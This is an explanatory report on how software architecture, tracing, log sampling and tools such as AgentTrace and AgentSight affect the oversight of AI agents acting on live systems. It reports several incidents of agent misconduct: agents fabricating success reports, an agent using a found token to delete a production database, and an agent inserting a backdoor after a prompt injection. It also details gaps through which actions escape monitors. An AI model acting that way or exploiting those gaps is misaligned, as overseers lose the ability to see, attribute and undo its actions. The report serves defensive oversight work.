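# How software architecture affects the oversight of AI agents

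## Agents, software architectures and what oversight requires

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies now let agents change live software, such as order databases, cloud servers and customer accounts. Overseeing an agent means being able to find out what it did and to intervene. How far anyone can do that depends on both the agent and the host system, the software in which the agent acts.

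Some host systems are monolithic, meaning a single large application with one database. Others consist of dozens of small programs that exchange messages over a network. Whether a system is monolithic is separate from how thoroughly it logs, so testing the impression that an agent is easier to oversee in a monolithic, heavily logged system requires distinguishing the two properties.

### How an agent acts on a host system

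The model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, sends it prompts, carries out its requests and keeps a record of the session. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. In Bolin's example, the user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, and the model first calls the "shell" tool with a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt under the same identifier as the request, and queries the model again. The loop can continue for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026)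 describes much the same loop in two other harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw.

The harness stores each request and the text that came back. For a command that prints a file, this record covers nearly everything that happened. But a billing system may change several database rows and call other programs, then return a bare confirmation to the harness. Only the billing system can record those changes and calls.

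The prompt is also a poor place to keep a lasting record. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier items with a shorter list. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that discarded messages are recoverable only if the harness stored them elsewhere, and Anthropic's hosted agents write their events to a separate log for that reason. Engineers can't simply rerun the agent to see what went wrong, because a model can act differently each time on the same inputs, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) explains. The paper adds that agents under pressure may fabricate reports of success, which makes an agent's closing message weak evidence of what it did.

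Harnesses differ greatly in the controls they include. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits the files and networks an agent can reach. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though with different models. An agent can evidently perform well with almost no oversight controls. Even in Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that external tools connected by a user have to enforce their own limits.

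### Monoliths, modular monoliths and microservices

James Lewis and Martin Fowler described the two main designs in their essay *Microservices* (2014). A monolith is an application that developers build and deploy as one unit, so even a small change means redeploying the whole application. The logic for handling a request runs in a single process, the parts communicate by function calls in memory, and the data usually sits in one database. Microservices divide the application into small services that teams can deploy separately. Each service runs in its own process, usually manages its own database, and communicates with the others over a network.

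Developers can group several changes to one database into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Transactions across many databases are hard to build, so developers of microservices tend to accept temporary inconsistency and rely on compensation, a new action that offsets a mistaken one.

A modular monolith falls between these designs. Shopify, which runs a platform for online shops, uses the term for a single application with strictly enforced boundaries between its business domains. The company had found that changing one part of its code, such as the tax calculation, could unexpectedly alter the results of another, such as shipping rates. Its engineers sorted about 6,000 classes (units of code) into components such as orders, shipping, inventory and billing, and built a tool to flag calls that crossed the boundaries. The tool only flagged these calls, and Shopify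 later conceded that the boundaries were still a social contract that developers could easily break. Module boundaries also constrain only code that goes through the application, so an agent with a password for the shared database can bypass them and write to any table the password gives it access to.

Many real systems fit none of these descriptions neatly. GitLab's main application has more than 2.2 million lines of Ruby, and the company has explored turning it into a modular monolith with satellite services. Will Larson writes in *Should we decompose our monolith?* that many engineering organisations use a mix of both designs, often because they never finished an earlier migration.

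The agent also has an architecture, which is easy to confuse with that of the host system. Microsoft's *Agents as a Modular Monolith* (2025) describes how to build a coordinating agent and several specialised ones as one application with shared logging. One benefit it lists is that developers can easily correlate logs and traces (a trace is the linked record of one request's path through a system). That benefit concerns what passes between the agents. If they act on a company's thirty services, the shared log records what the agents sent and what came back, but not the work inside each service. Conversely, an agent spread over several machines can act on a host system that consists of one program and one database.

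### One complaint, four actions

For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer complaints. A customer ordered two lamps and received one. The agent gives the customer 40 euros of store credit, changes the order's status from "delivered" to "partly delivered", and raises the stock count by one because the second lamp never left the warehouse. Then it emails the customer an apology. Each action is a tool call, and the harness receives a short confirmation after each one.

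If the shop runs on a monolith, the first three actions are writes to one database. A developer could give the agent a single tool that makes all three in one transaction. If the agent has a separate tool for each write instead, it makes three separate changes and may fail after the second. In the distributed version, the credit belongs to a billing service, the status to an order service and the stock count to an inventory service, each with its own database and logs. In both versions the email leaves the system, and once it reaches the customer's mail provider, the shop can't recall it by changing its own data.

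### Four abilities

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful oversight requires that humans can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. The abilities to attribute actions and to undo them deserve the same standing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution, which links an action to a particular agent or person, as a separate function. It also lists rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, separately from the "oversight layers" through which a person intervenes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly distinguishes stopping an act from establishing who authorised it, what record makes it reviewable and what repair remains possible.

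In the shop, seeing means that an overseer can tell that a credit balance rose by 40 euros at 2:05 and that a stock count changed a second later. Attributing those changes means tying them to this agent, rather than to a clerk or a nightly script, and to the person or company on whose authority it acted. Limiting means being able to rule out an action or hold it back before it takes effect, for example with a 50-euro ceiling on credits, and to halt the agent midway. Undoing means restoring the earlier state, or offsetting the change if it cannot be erased.

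A system can have any one of these and lack others. For example, when a stranger's agent probes a company's public interface, the company can see the requests in its records but, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains, has no direct way to attribute them to whoever runs the agent.

Anthropic's early hosted agents were contained but hard to observe. The company ran each agent's harness, session log and workspace together in one container, an isolated environment on a server. The container limited where the agent could work, though imperfectly, because it also held access credentials alongside the agent's code. From outside, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked alike. Engineers would have had to open a shell inside the container to tell them apart, but the container often held customer data too, so Anthropic concluded that it essentially could not debug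 the system.

In an April 2026 incident, the hosting company Railway's interface lacked the ability to limit or undo an agent's actions. A customer's coding agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume of a production database. The token tied the request to the customer's account, so the deletion could be attributed at least to that account, but the interface treated the agent exactly as it would have treated a deployment script. Abdelwahab recounts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the interface ran any authenticated deletion immediately and offered no way to reverse it. Railway later recovered the data.

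Railway's first remedy, introduced within the week, was to delay deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. This gave customers two days to reverse a deletion, but an agent with the same token could still order one, and its request would still look like any script's.

Engineers are closer to some of these abilities than to others. Steinder and Franke rate thirteen building blocks of a future platform for agents by how much work each needs. They place identity and authorisation within reach of existing mechanisms, while recording an agent's whole course of action and checking its tool calls need new engineering. Undoing work of many steps is furthest off and, in their view, needs new theory, because ordinary compensation assumes that developers know the steps in advance, and an agent decides them as it goes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research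 Priorities* (2026) also calls the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour less mature.

When an agent's actions are hard to undo, oversight has to rely more on limiting what the agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that irreversible actions call for real-time intervention, such as a confirmation prompt before any high-impact action, as well as later review. By that reasoning, the shop should check the apology before it goes out, but can probably wait until morning to correct a wrong stock count.

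### How a system is divided and how well it is recorded

To learn that an application is a monolith is to learn how its developers divided it, or declined to. What the application records about each change is a separate decision. The shop could therefore exist in four versions:

| | Well recorded | Poorly recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Monolith** | One log covers all three changes. Each entry gives the time, the old and new values, the agent's identity and the complaint number. | The database holds only current values. The balance is 40 euros higher, and nobody can tell who raised it or why. |
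| **Distributed** | Billing, orders and inventory each keep entries of that quality, and all of them carry the complaint number, so an overseer can join them. | Each service logs in its own format, with no common number. An overseer has to match entries by their times and guess. |

Someone who praises the monolithic, heavily logged system is usually comparing the top left cell with the bottom right. Those cells differ in both properties, so the comparison cannot show which one made the difference. A fair test of the architecture compares cells within one column. Anthropic's redesign of its hosted agents presents the same problem, except that here the divided system looks better. The company split the old container into separate parts, and a new harness can now resume a failed session from the log. But the same redesign also moved the log to durable storage outside the container, and a durable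 log might have brought much of that benefit to the undivided version.

The two properties can vary independently, but each can make the other easier or harder to achieve. In *Large-Scale Agile*, James Shore writes that with microservices, operations staff go from deploying and monitoring one application to dozens or even hundreds of services. Each service is another place where the complaint number can be lost. But distribution can also make tracing easier. Steinder and Franke point to proxies that sit beside each service, intercept its network traffic and emit traces without any change to the application's code. Function calls inside a monolith never cross the network, so these proxies cannot observe them, and recording them requires instrumentation inside the program.

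## Following one action through a monolith and through microservices

To find out what an agent did to the shop, an overseer has to work backwards from whatever the software recorded. A monolith keeps most of that record in one place, but in a distributed system each service holds a part of it, and somebody has to join the parts. Engineers developed distributed tracing to do this, mainly to find out why a request was slow or had failed. Their experience is a useful guide to what an overseer of agents can expect, although finding a harmful action is a different job from finding a fault.

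### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers usually sort the records of a running system into logs, metrics and traces, which *TopoEvo* (2026) calls the three pillars of observability. A log is a series of entries about single events, such as "credit of 40 euros issued to customer 8812". A metric is a number that the system measures repeatedly, such as requests per second or the share of requests that fail. A trace is the linked record of one request. It consists of spans, each of which records one step: which service did the work, what operation it performed, when it started, how long it took and whether it succeeded.

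In the shop, a metric might show that the number of credits tripled in an hour, but not who received them. The log entry identifies the customer but doesn't show what led the billing code to issue the credit. The trace connects the credit to the request that caused it.

An investigator usually needs more than one kind of record. For *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled the evidence needed to diagnose 400 deliberately caused failures in an online shop built for testing. In 62.5% of the cases the evidence came from at least two of the three kinds of record, and in 31% from all three. Metrics were part of the evidence in 92.8% of cases, logs in 56.2% and traces in 43.0%. A company that invests in tracing but neglects its logs will still lack some of the evidence it needs to diagnose failures.

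### How a trace comes together

Suppose the shop gives its agent a single tool for settling a complaint. In the distributed version, the tool call goes to a complaints service. That service calls billing, orders and inventory in turn, then queues a job for a separate program, the email worker, to send the apology later. Tracing this request takes four steps.

1. When the request arrives, the complaints service generates a trace identifier, a number long enough to be unique, and opens the first span.
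2. Before it calls billing, it writes the trace identifier and the identifier of its own span into the headers of the network request. A public standard, W3C Trace Context, fixes the format, so services written in different languages can read each other's headers.
3. Billing reads the headers and opens its own span, which names the complaints span as its parent. If billing calls another service, it passes the trace identifier on in the same way.
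4. Each service sends its finished spans to a collector. The collector groups the spans that share a trace identifier and uses the parent references to arrange them in a tree.

Each service also has to pass the identifier from the code that receives a request to the code that sends the next one. Programs either hand it from function to function or keep it in storage attached to the current task. The identifier often travels with other information. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists deadlines, priority labels and the requester's identity among the things that can accompany a request. A service that loses this information may therefore lose the record of who asked for the work as well as which request it belonged to.

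### The records each version leaves

In the monolith, the same tool call reaches one program. The program makes the three changes in one transaction and then hands the email to a mail library. No header is necessary, because the work never leaves the process until the email goes out. With ordinary settings and no special effort by the developers, the two versions would leave roughly these records:

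| Record | Monolith | Microservices |
|---|---|---|
| **Network requests** | One entry for the incoming tool call | One entry each at complaints, billing, orders and inventory |
| **Spans** | One for the whole request, and more only if developers add them | One per service, plus one from the email worker if the queued job carries the identifier |
| **Application logs** | Entries from all parts of the code in one log | Entries in five logs, often in different formats |
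| **Database changes** | Three changed rows in one transaction | One changed row in each of three databases, with no shared transaction number |
| **Metrics** | Request count and response time for the whole application | Request count and response time for each service |

The monolith's big advantage is in the database row, because the database itself links the three changes even if nobody planned for tracing. In the distributed version, the credit and the stock count are linked only if every service passed the identifier on and recorded it. The distributed version has the advantage in the rows about requests and spans, where it produces several records and the monolith produces one.

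If the agent had four separate tools, both versions would receive four requests with nothing to link them. Linking them would require telemetry from the agent's side, because knowledge of the host system alone isn't enough.

### Where the chain breaks

A service breaks the chain when it does its work but doesn't pass the identifier on. Dang and colleagues compare this to a parcel depot that forwards a package without scanning it, so the package arrives but its tracking record stops midway. In the shop, this is most likely to happen at the email queue. If a developer puts the address and the text into the queued job but leaves out the trace identifier, the worker still sends the apology and every functional test passes, but the email is recorded under a new trace that isn't linked to any complaint.

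Dang and colleagues, most of them at TikTok, studied the services behind a large video platform. In a snapshot from July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services had at least one such break. The breaks are hard to recognise because legitimate work can look the same. When the team inspected 1,088 calls that appeared to start on their own, only 15.6% were parts of a user's request that had lost their context. Another 53.3% had no user request behind them or were meant to run separately, like a timed cache refresh. The rest came from mismatched settings or from helper programs that lacked an identity of their own. An overseer who finds a stock change with no recorded parent has the same problem, since the change could come from a nightly script or from an agent's action that lost its label.

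Small failure rates add up across services. If each of *n* services independently passes the identifier on with probability *p*, the probability of an unbroken trace is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.98, about 94% of traces through the three services that the shop's complaint service calls would be unbroken (0.98³). For 20 services, the figure is about 67% (0.98²⁰), so about a third of traces would have a gap. To keep 95% of traces through 20 services unbroken, each service would have to pass the identifier on about 99.7% of the time.

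Real services don't fail independently, because many use the same library to pass identifiers on, and a fault in it breaks all of them together. In the extreme case where all 20 services depend on one library that works for 98% of requests, 98% of traces are complete and the other 2% lose every link. A repair to shared code can also fix more than one call. In the Backstitch project, 66 repairs to shared libraries fixed 123 calls.

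The formula also counts a whole trace as lost if one branch is missing, but for a particular action, only the services between it and the original request matter. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) examined 6.5 million traces from one day in December 2022 and found them wide but shallow. The average depth in the three workloads studied was between 2.3 and 3.8 levels, though some traces contained more than 100,000 service executions. At *p* = 0.98, an action four handoffs from the original request stays linked to it 92% of the time.

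Deep traces at Meta were much less complete than that. Call paths ended early because a service had hit a limit on how much trace data it could send, records got lost, or a service had no tracing. In the workload that ranks posts for a user's feed, 80% of the paths that reached the third level broke off there. Most traces in that workload didn't reach that level, so an average over all traces would hide the problem. An agent's unusual action could easily produce one of the less common deep traces.

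The completeness of traces varies a lot between companies and years. DOCC Lab's *Characterizing microservice architectures* reports on traces that the Chinese company Alibaba released. After discarding inconsistent traces, researchers could use 58.32% of the 2021 traces and 86.42% of the 2022 traces. A reconstruction method called Casper raised these shares to 83.82% and 98.6%.

Companies can also fix the code that breaks traces. Backstitch uses a language-model agent to search the code for the place where a request lost its context. It replays traffic to check that the suspicious call depends on a user's request, proposes a change, and replays the traffic again to test it. The platform's engineers review the change before it goes live. Over 112 days, the share of monitored calls with a break that needed fixing fell from 20.12% to 8.55%. Before that, fixing a break by hand took an engineer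 a median of 90 minutes, not counting review. Companies can therefore reduce the number of broken traces, but new code keeps creating more.

Clocks cause subtler errors because each server has its own. If the inventory server's clock runs 300 milliseconds behind, its log may date the stock change before the request that caused it. Parent references resolve that case, because a parent span must have started before its child, but they don't show the order of two calls from the same parent. Canopy, Meta's tracing system, records which service called which but not whether one call had to finish before the next could begin. The safest evidence of whether the shop issued the credit before or after it changed the order status is when the complaints service sent each request, since both times come from one clock. A monolith usually avoids this problem within a single request, though not when several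 copies of it run on different servers.

Records also expire at different times. Meta kept traces for 30 days but kept a history of which services existed and communicated for 22 months. With those periods, an investigator looking into an incident a year later could establish that billing and inventory were in contact, but not what they sent each other about a given customer. In the distributed shop, if billing keeps its logs for 90 days and inventory for 14, an overseer can reconstruct all the events behind the complaint only within the first 14 days. A company could set one period for all its services, but when separate teams manage the logs, someone has to make sure that the periods match.

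### Sampling before and after the outcome

Most large systems don't keep every trace. Meta recorded only a sample of requests, yet 30 days of traces filled 13.1 petabytes. Splitting a system into services adds to the volume. When someone opened the notifications tab at Meta, the median trace of the resulting work contained 498 service executions, where a monolith might record a single span.

The method that uses fewer resources is head-based sampling, in which the system decides at the start of a request, usually at random, whether to record it. For one advertising workload, Meta recorded 0.01% of requests, or one in 10,000. That is enough to estimate typical response times, but almost useless for finding a rare event. If the shop sampled at this rate and its agent issued one wrongful credit, the chance of having a trace of it would be one in 10,000. If the agent issued 100, the chance of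 having at least one trace would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, and it would take roughly 6,900 to reach 50%.

Tail-based sampling waits until a request's outcome is known before deciding whether to keep its trace. Every service records its spans, and the collector holds them until the request seems to have finished. The collector then applies a rule, such as keeping all requests that failed or took more than two seconds, and 1% of the rest. This uses more resources, because the services must produce and send every span, including those the collector will discard. The collector can also decide before late work has happened, such as an apology that the email worker sends ten minutes after the request.

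Tail-based sampling preserves a rare harmful action only if the sampling rule matches it. Rules written for engineers match errors and delays. *TrioXpert* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter for incident analysis, which keeps the slowest 5% of each type of call, together with the calls that led to them. A wrongful credit of 40 euros takes the normal time and completes successfully, so this filter would discard it, as would most tail-based rules. The shop would need a rule based on the action itself, such as one that keeps every trace containing a change to a customer's balance.

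Agents are easier to handle if they have their own accounts, because the shop can recognise the sender when a request arrives. It can then record every request from an agent and sample only the rest. Canopy already lets engineers choose a sampling policy based on attributes of the incoming request. But engineers should watch for caps on the number of traces. Meta limited the advertising workload to 65 traces per second, and an out-of-control agent sending thousands of requests would exceed a cap like that just when the traces matter most. Even if the shop keeps the traces, a monitor may not read them all.

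### How hard diagnosis is with the records in hand

Even complete records can be hard to use. In *Fault analysis and debugging of microservice systems*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined a survey of industry practice with experiments on a test system, and concluded that engineers strongly need better tools for analysing and displaying traces. The test system, TrainTicket, sells imaginary train tickets through 41 microservices. The team reproduced industrial faults in it, including one in which messages could appear in the wrong order even if every service worked correctly, because nothing controlled the sequence in which services delivered them.

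Zhang, Jia and colleagues interviewed 15 developers and reliability engineers about how they find the cause of a failure, for *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026). The engineers start from a request that went wrong and follow its trace downwards, from each suspicious span to the calls beneath it, until they reach the deepest one that looks abnormal. Then they check whether the fault is in one copy of a service, the whole service or the machine underneath, and use metrics and logs to separate the cause from its consequences.

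The volume of normal activity makes this slow. In one database failure that Sun and colleagues examined, only 12 of more than 8,000 spans were abnormal. They also had a single language model diagnose 20 incidents from their metrics, logs and traces. Two experienced engineers judged half of the diagnoses factually wrong, and some of the plausible ones relied on invented steps.

Models have since become much better at this. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RCAtlas, a benchmark built from 90 failures in eight public datasets. Each case gives the diagnosing program a period in which something went wrong, a list of components and up to 5.6 million rows of recorded data. The score is the share of cases in which the program's first answer names a true root cause. A random guess scores 5.5%, and the best statistical method scores 38.9%. OpenAI's Codex, which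 was free to write its own queries and analysis code, scored 87.0% with the model GPT-6.1 Sol. On cheaper models, published agents that had to follow a fixed diagnostic procedure averaged between 16% and 53%, while simple harnesses that let the model investigate as it liked averaged between 65% and 77%. Cost is not a great obstacle, since a cheap model in Codex got 68.9% right for less than one cent per case.

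An overseer who reads only the spans in a trace can miss a service that has stopped receiving requests, because that service produces no spans. In one RCAtlas case, a configuration fault cut off an inventory service, so the shopping-cart service could no longer reach it. The inventory service's traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, so it reported no errors. An agent that followed the chain of failing calls stopped at the shopping cart and blamed it. Codex compared every component before and during the failure, found the cart's log entries about refused connections, and named the inventory service.

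In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same mistake on a larger scale. They analysed 5,000 diagnostic runs on 500 failures in TrainTicket. The runs used nine agent frameworks with one model, and one of those frameworks with a second model. Accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 90.0%. Among the failed runs they examined closely, 30.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44.2% of those by Qwen 3.5 Plus treated silence or missing data as a sign of health.

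Their results also show that a longer chain between cause and symptom makes diagnosis harder for some agents. Claude Code, running on the Qwen model, found the cause in 89.5% of cases when it was two steps from the visible symptom, but in only 57.1% when it was five steps away. Sonnet, in another framework, found it in 88.2% and 85.7% of cases, which suggests that a better model can largely make up for the distance. But models that named the right service often got the route wrong. Lu and colleagues scored the links that each agent drew between services on a scale from 0 to 1, and even in correctly diagnosed cases no configuration averaged more than 0.67. The name may be enough for an engineer who only wants to restart the broken service, but an overseer who has to explain how an agent's request led to a changed balance also needs the links.

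*SREGym* (2026) tests agents on 90 problems in a running system. They must diagnose and repair each failure amid background noise and sometimes several related faults. Frontier agents' results differed by up to 40% depending on the kind of failure.

These scores probably overestimate how well an overseer would do. Bi and colleagues removed 56 of the 542 cases they screened because neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the data. Cai and colleagues likewise included only failures where an expert could follow the whole chain in the traces, logs and metrics. These exclusions are sensible for a fair test, but they leave out the events that an overseer would find hardest. The tests also begin with an alarm, so the investigator knows that something has slowed down or stopped, and roughly when. An agent that credits the wrong customer slows nothing down, and none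 of these benchmarks measures whether an overseer would notice that a successful request was a bad one.

### What a monolith leaves unrecorded

Most of the difficulties described so far are drawbacks of microservices, but dividing a system into services also provides evidence of what happened. Proxies can record calls that cross a network, but not function calls inside a monolith.

Suppose that marking an order as partly delivered also reduces the customer's loyalty points. In the distributed shop, the order service would call a loyalty service, and the trace would contain a span for that call. In the monolith, one function calls another, and the only sign of the change may be a lower points balance in the database. Shopify's engineers found a similar hidden connection when changes to their tax code altered shipping rates. An overseer who reviews the agent's work on the complaint in the monolith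 would see a successful request and three expected changes, and might never check the points.

Traces of microservices also miss what happens inside each service. Cai and colleagues point out that spans recording calls between services don't reveal anomalies inside the Java runtime, the program that executes Java code. At Meta, developers typically record only that a service ran, not what its functions did. That can leave out a lot in a service like Meta's www, a single program that predates the company's adoption of microservices and offers 11,359 different operations. A trace may show which operation a request used and which other services www called, but the work in between is hidden, as it would be in any monolith.

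Developers can fill the gap by adding spans or log entries to the important functions. This can be comparatively easy in a monolith, because the code is in one place and the identifier rarely has to leave the process. But many monoliths have queues for background jobs, and the identifier can be lost in a queue just as it can between services. For tracing, the number of handoffs and the care taken at each one matter more than whether the system is called a monolith or microservices.

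None of the studies described above directly compares how well overseers do with a monolith and with microservices. RCAtlas, TrainTicket and the systems of Cai and colleagues all consist of microservices, with no monolith for comparison. A fair comparison would require building the same shop both ways, recording both equally well, letting an agent take the same harmful actions in each, and measuring how many of those actions overseers found and how long it took to find them. Results on how well agents write code in a monolith can't replace that experiment, because they measure whether the agent completes its task. An agent that works faster in a single codebase may also make more changes for its overseer to check.

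## Linking an agent's stated intent to its effects on the system

A trace of the shop's services starts when the agent's request arrives, so it contains nothing about the complaint behind the request. The harness records the complaint, the agent's reasoning and the tool call, but little of what happens as a result of the call. To judge whether an action was right, an overseer has to join the two records. Researchers have built several tools for this, most of which work well on a single machine but less well across multiple machines.

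### Two records of one command

Suppose the shop's agent has a shell tool, which runs commands on one of the shop's servers. To correct the stock count for the missing lamp, the agent runs a Python script that a former employee left behind, and the script prints "1 item updated". The script also overwrites the shop's price file and uploads the stock list to a supplier. The records would look roughly like this:

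| | Harness | Operating system | Shop's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complaint and reasoning** | Full text | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Command** | Its text and the printed reply | The processes it started, with their arguments | Nothing |
| **Price file** | Nothing | A write to the file | Nothing |
| **Upload** | Nothing | A connection to the supplier's address | Nothing |
| **Stock count** | The words "1 item updated" | A connection to the database | The new value, and the old one if the shop keeps a history |

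No column shows whether the upload was part of the agent's work on the complaint. The upload appears in the operating system's record without a reason, and the harness's record includes the agent's reason for running the script but omits the upload.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "semantic gap" between an agent's stated intent and its effects on the system. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to tidy some code. While looking up documentation, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and inserts a backdoor. A log inside the application would show a successful call to "execute script", and a system log would show a shell writing to a file. Both entries would be accurate, but they would look the same if the agent had only tidied the code.

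The gap between intent and effects is smaller for ordinary software, because engineers can read a program's code to learn what it should do. Steinder and Franke point out that operating systems assume a process's behaviour follows from its program text and its inputs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so engineers have no code to compare its file writes against. The closest substitute is the conversation, meaning the user's request, the developer's instructions and whatever the model wrote before each tool call.

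An agent's own explanations are the weakest evidence of intent, because the agent can misreport what it is doing. The user's request is more reliable. If a user complains about a missing lamp and the agent changes prices, a reviewer can see from the complaint that the user didn't ask for the change, whatever reason the agent gives.

Error reports don't reliably link an agent's intent to its effects either. In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how engineers monitor and repair agent systems, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional searches for unusual log entries are inadequate for failures such as a badly conceived plan. They also warn against treating a finished task as a successful one. For example, a software build can end normally and still produce a program full of bugs.

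### Recording the agent from inside the application

The most direct way to record intent is to add logging to the agent's own program. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that does this without changes to the agent's code. It produces three kinds of record:

- **Operational records** cover the agent's methods, the named functions that make up its program. AgentTrace replaces each public method with a wrapper that logs the start, runs the original, and then logs either the duration and a summary of the result or the error.
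- **Cognitive records** contain the prompts, the model's replies and any reasoning the model returns in a marked section or in a field such as "plan".
- **Contextual records** cover the agent's dealings with other systems. The package modifies common Python libraries for web requests, databases and caches, so a database query produces a span with the query and the number of rows.

Each record has a unique identifier, a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier. The spans nest, so an overseer can start from a database query and find the method that issued it and the model reply that preceded it. These records largely link intent to effect for an agent that reaches the shop's database through one of these libraries.

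AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no timings, and they don't test whether the records help anyone catch a harmful action. They also chose to let the agent continue when the export of its records fails, with local files as a fallback. This prevents a logging fault from stopping the agent, but an overseer watching a remote dashboard may see nothing while the agent keeps working.

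Records from different agents are easier to combine if they use the same names. In 2025, Moshkovich and Zeltyn's *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, metrics and logs, has since developed a detailed set. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and invoking an agent, and lists tool execution as a standard operation. A span can include the agent's identifier, name and version, the model, and a conversation identifier.

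By default, however, these spans leave out most of the evidence of intent, because developers have to opt in to recording the system instructions and chat history. This is reasonable, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. But an overseer with only the default fields would learn that the shop's agent called a model and then a tool, and not what the customer had complained about.

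The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider, 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools), and 1.41 required the name of a tool span to include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing instrumentation to keep the old version as the default until users opt in to the new one. Two programs in one company can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for the new name will miss the older program's records. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of August 21.

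Suppliers are adopting the standard anyway. In October 2026 Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its platform as a public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). This is especially useful for agents that Anthropic hosts, because customers can't install their own probes on its servers. For other agents, someone has to instrument each framework and update the instrumentation as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes substantial engineering time, and describes a trial in which agents do much of the work and engineers review the result.

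Even complete instrumentation of the agent's program can't record what happens inside the shell commands it runs. AgentTrace's modified libraries are loaded only in the agent's Python process. When the agent runs a command, the operating system starts a new process with unmodified libraries, and that process can start others. The harness receives only what the command prints.

In a scripted task in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script on the same machine, which the agent had not started, then read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a widely used tool for tracing from inside the application, recorded the agent's model calls and tool use but not the monitoring script's actions. Langfuse can connect programs written to pass each other a trace identifier, but an ordinary file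 doesn't carry one.

### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight collects both records from outside the agent's program. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each eBPF program before loading it. AgentSight works in four steps.

1. **It reads the model traffic.** The agent encrypts its messages to the model provider. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that send and receive data. There it can copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption.
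2. **It records kernel events.** Other probes report when a process starts a program, opens a file or connects to a network address. A filter follows the agent's descendants, meaning the processes it started, the processes those started, and so on. It discards events from all other processes.
3. **It joins the two streams.** AgentSight compares the ancestry of the process, the time since the model's last response, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and the arguments. An argument matches if a file name, address or command in the response reappears in the system event.
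4. **A second model reads the joined record.** AgentSight asks it to act as a security analyst, explain anything suspicious and give a confidence score.

In the shop, the model's response contains the command to run the stock script. A tenth of a second later, a shell descended from the agent starts Python with the same script name. Ancestry, timing and arguments all match, so the link is strong. The write to the price file is harder to link because that file doesn't appear in the response. If the script first spends two seconds on the stock count, the write also falls outside the time window. Only ancestry then connects the write to the agent, and ancestry alone can't identify which of the agent's responses caused it. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how AgentSight weighs the three signals when they conflict.

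This design avoids much of the maintenance that OpenTelemetry describes, because kernel interfaces and network protocols change more slowly than agent frameworks. An agent also can't escape monitoring simply by using a shell. But whoever installs AgentSight needs control of the machine the agent runs on, and the probes have to work with the encryption library the agent uses.

### What the tests measured

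Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed down Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran three workflows three times each, with and without monitoring. Exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer (132.33 seconds instead of 127.98), writing code took 4.9% longer, and compiling a repository took 0.4% longer. These figures are rough because there were so few runs. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% from running AgentSight on similar tasks five times each. Both sets of results suggest that slowdown is not a serious obstacle to this kind of monitoring, but they cover only the agent's completion time, not the cost of having a second model read the records.

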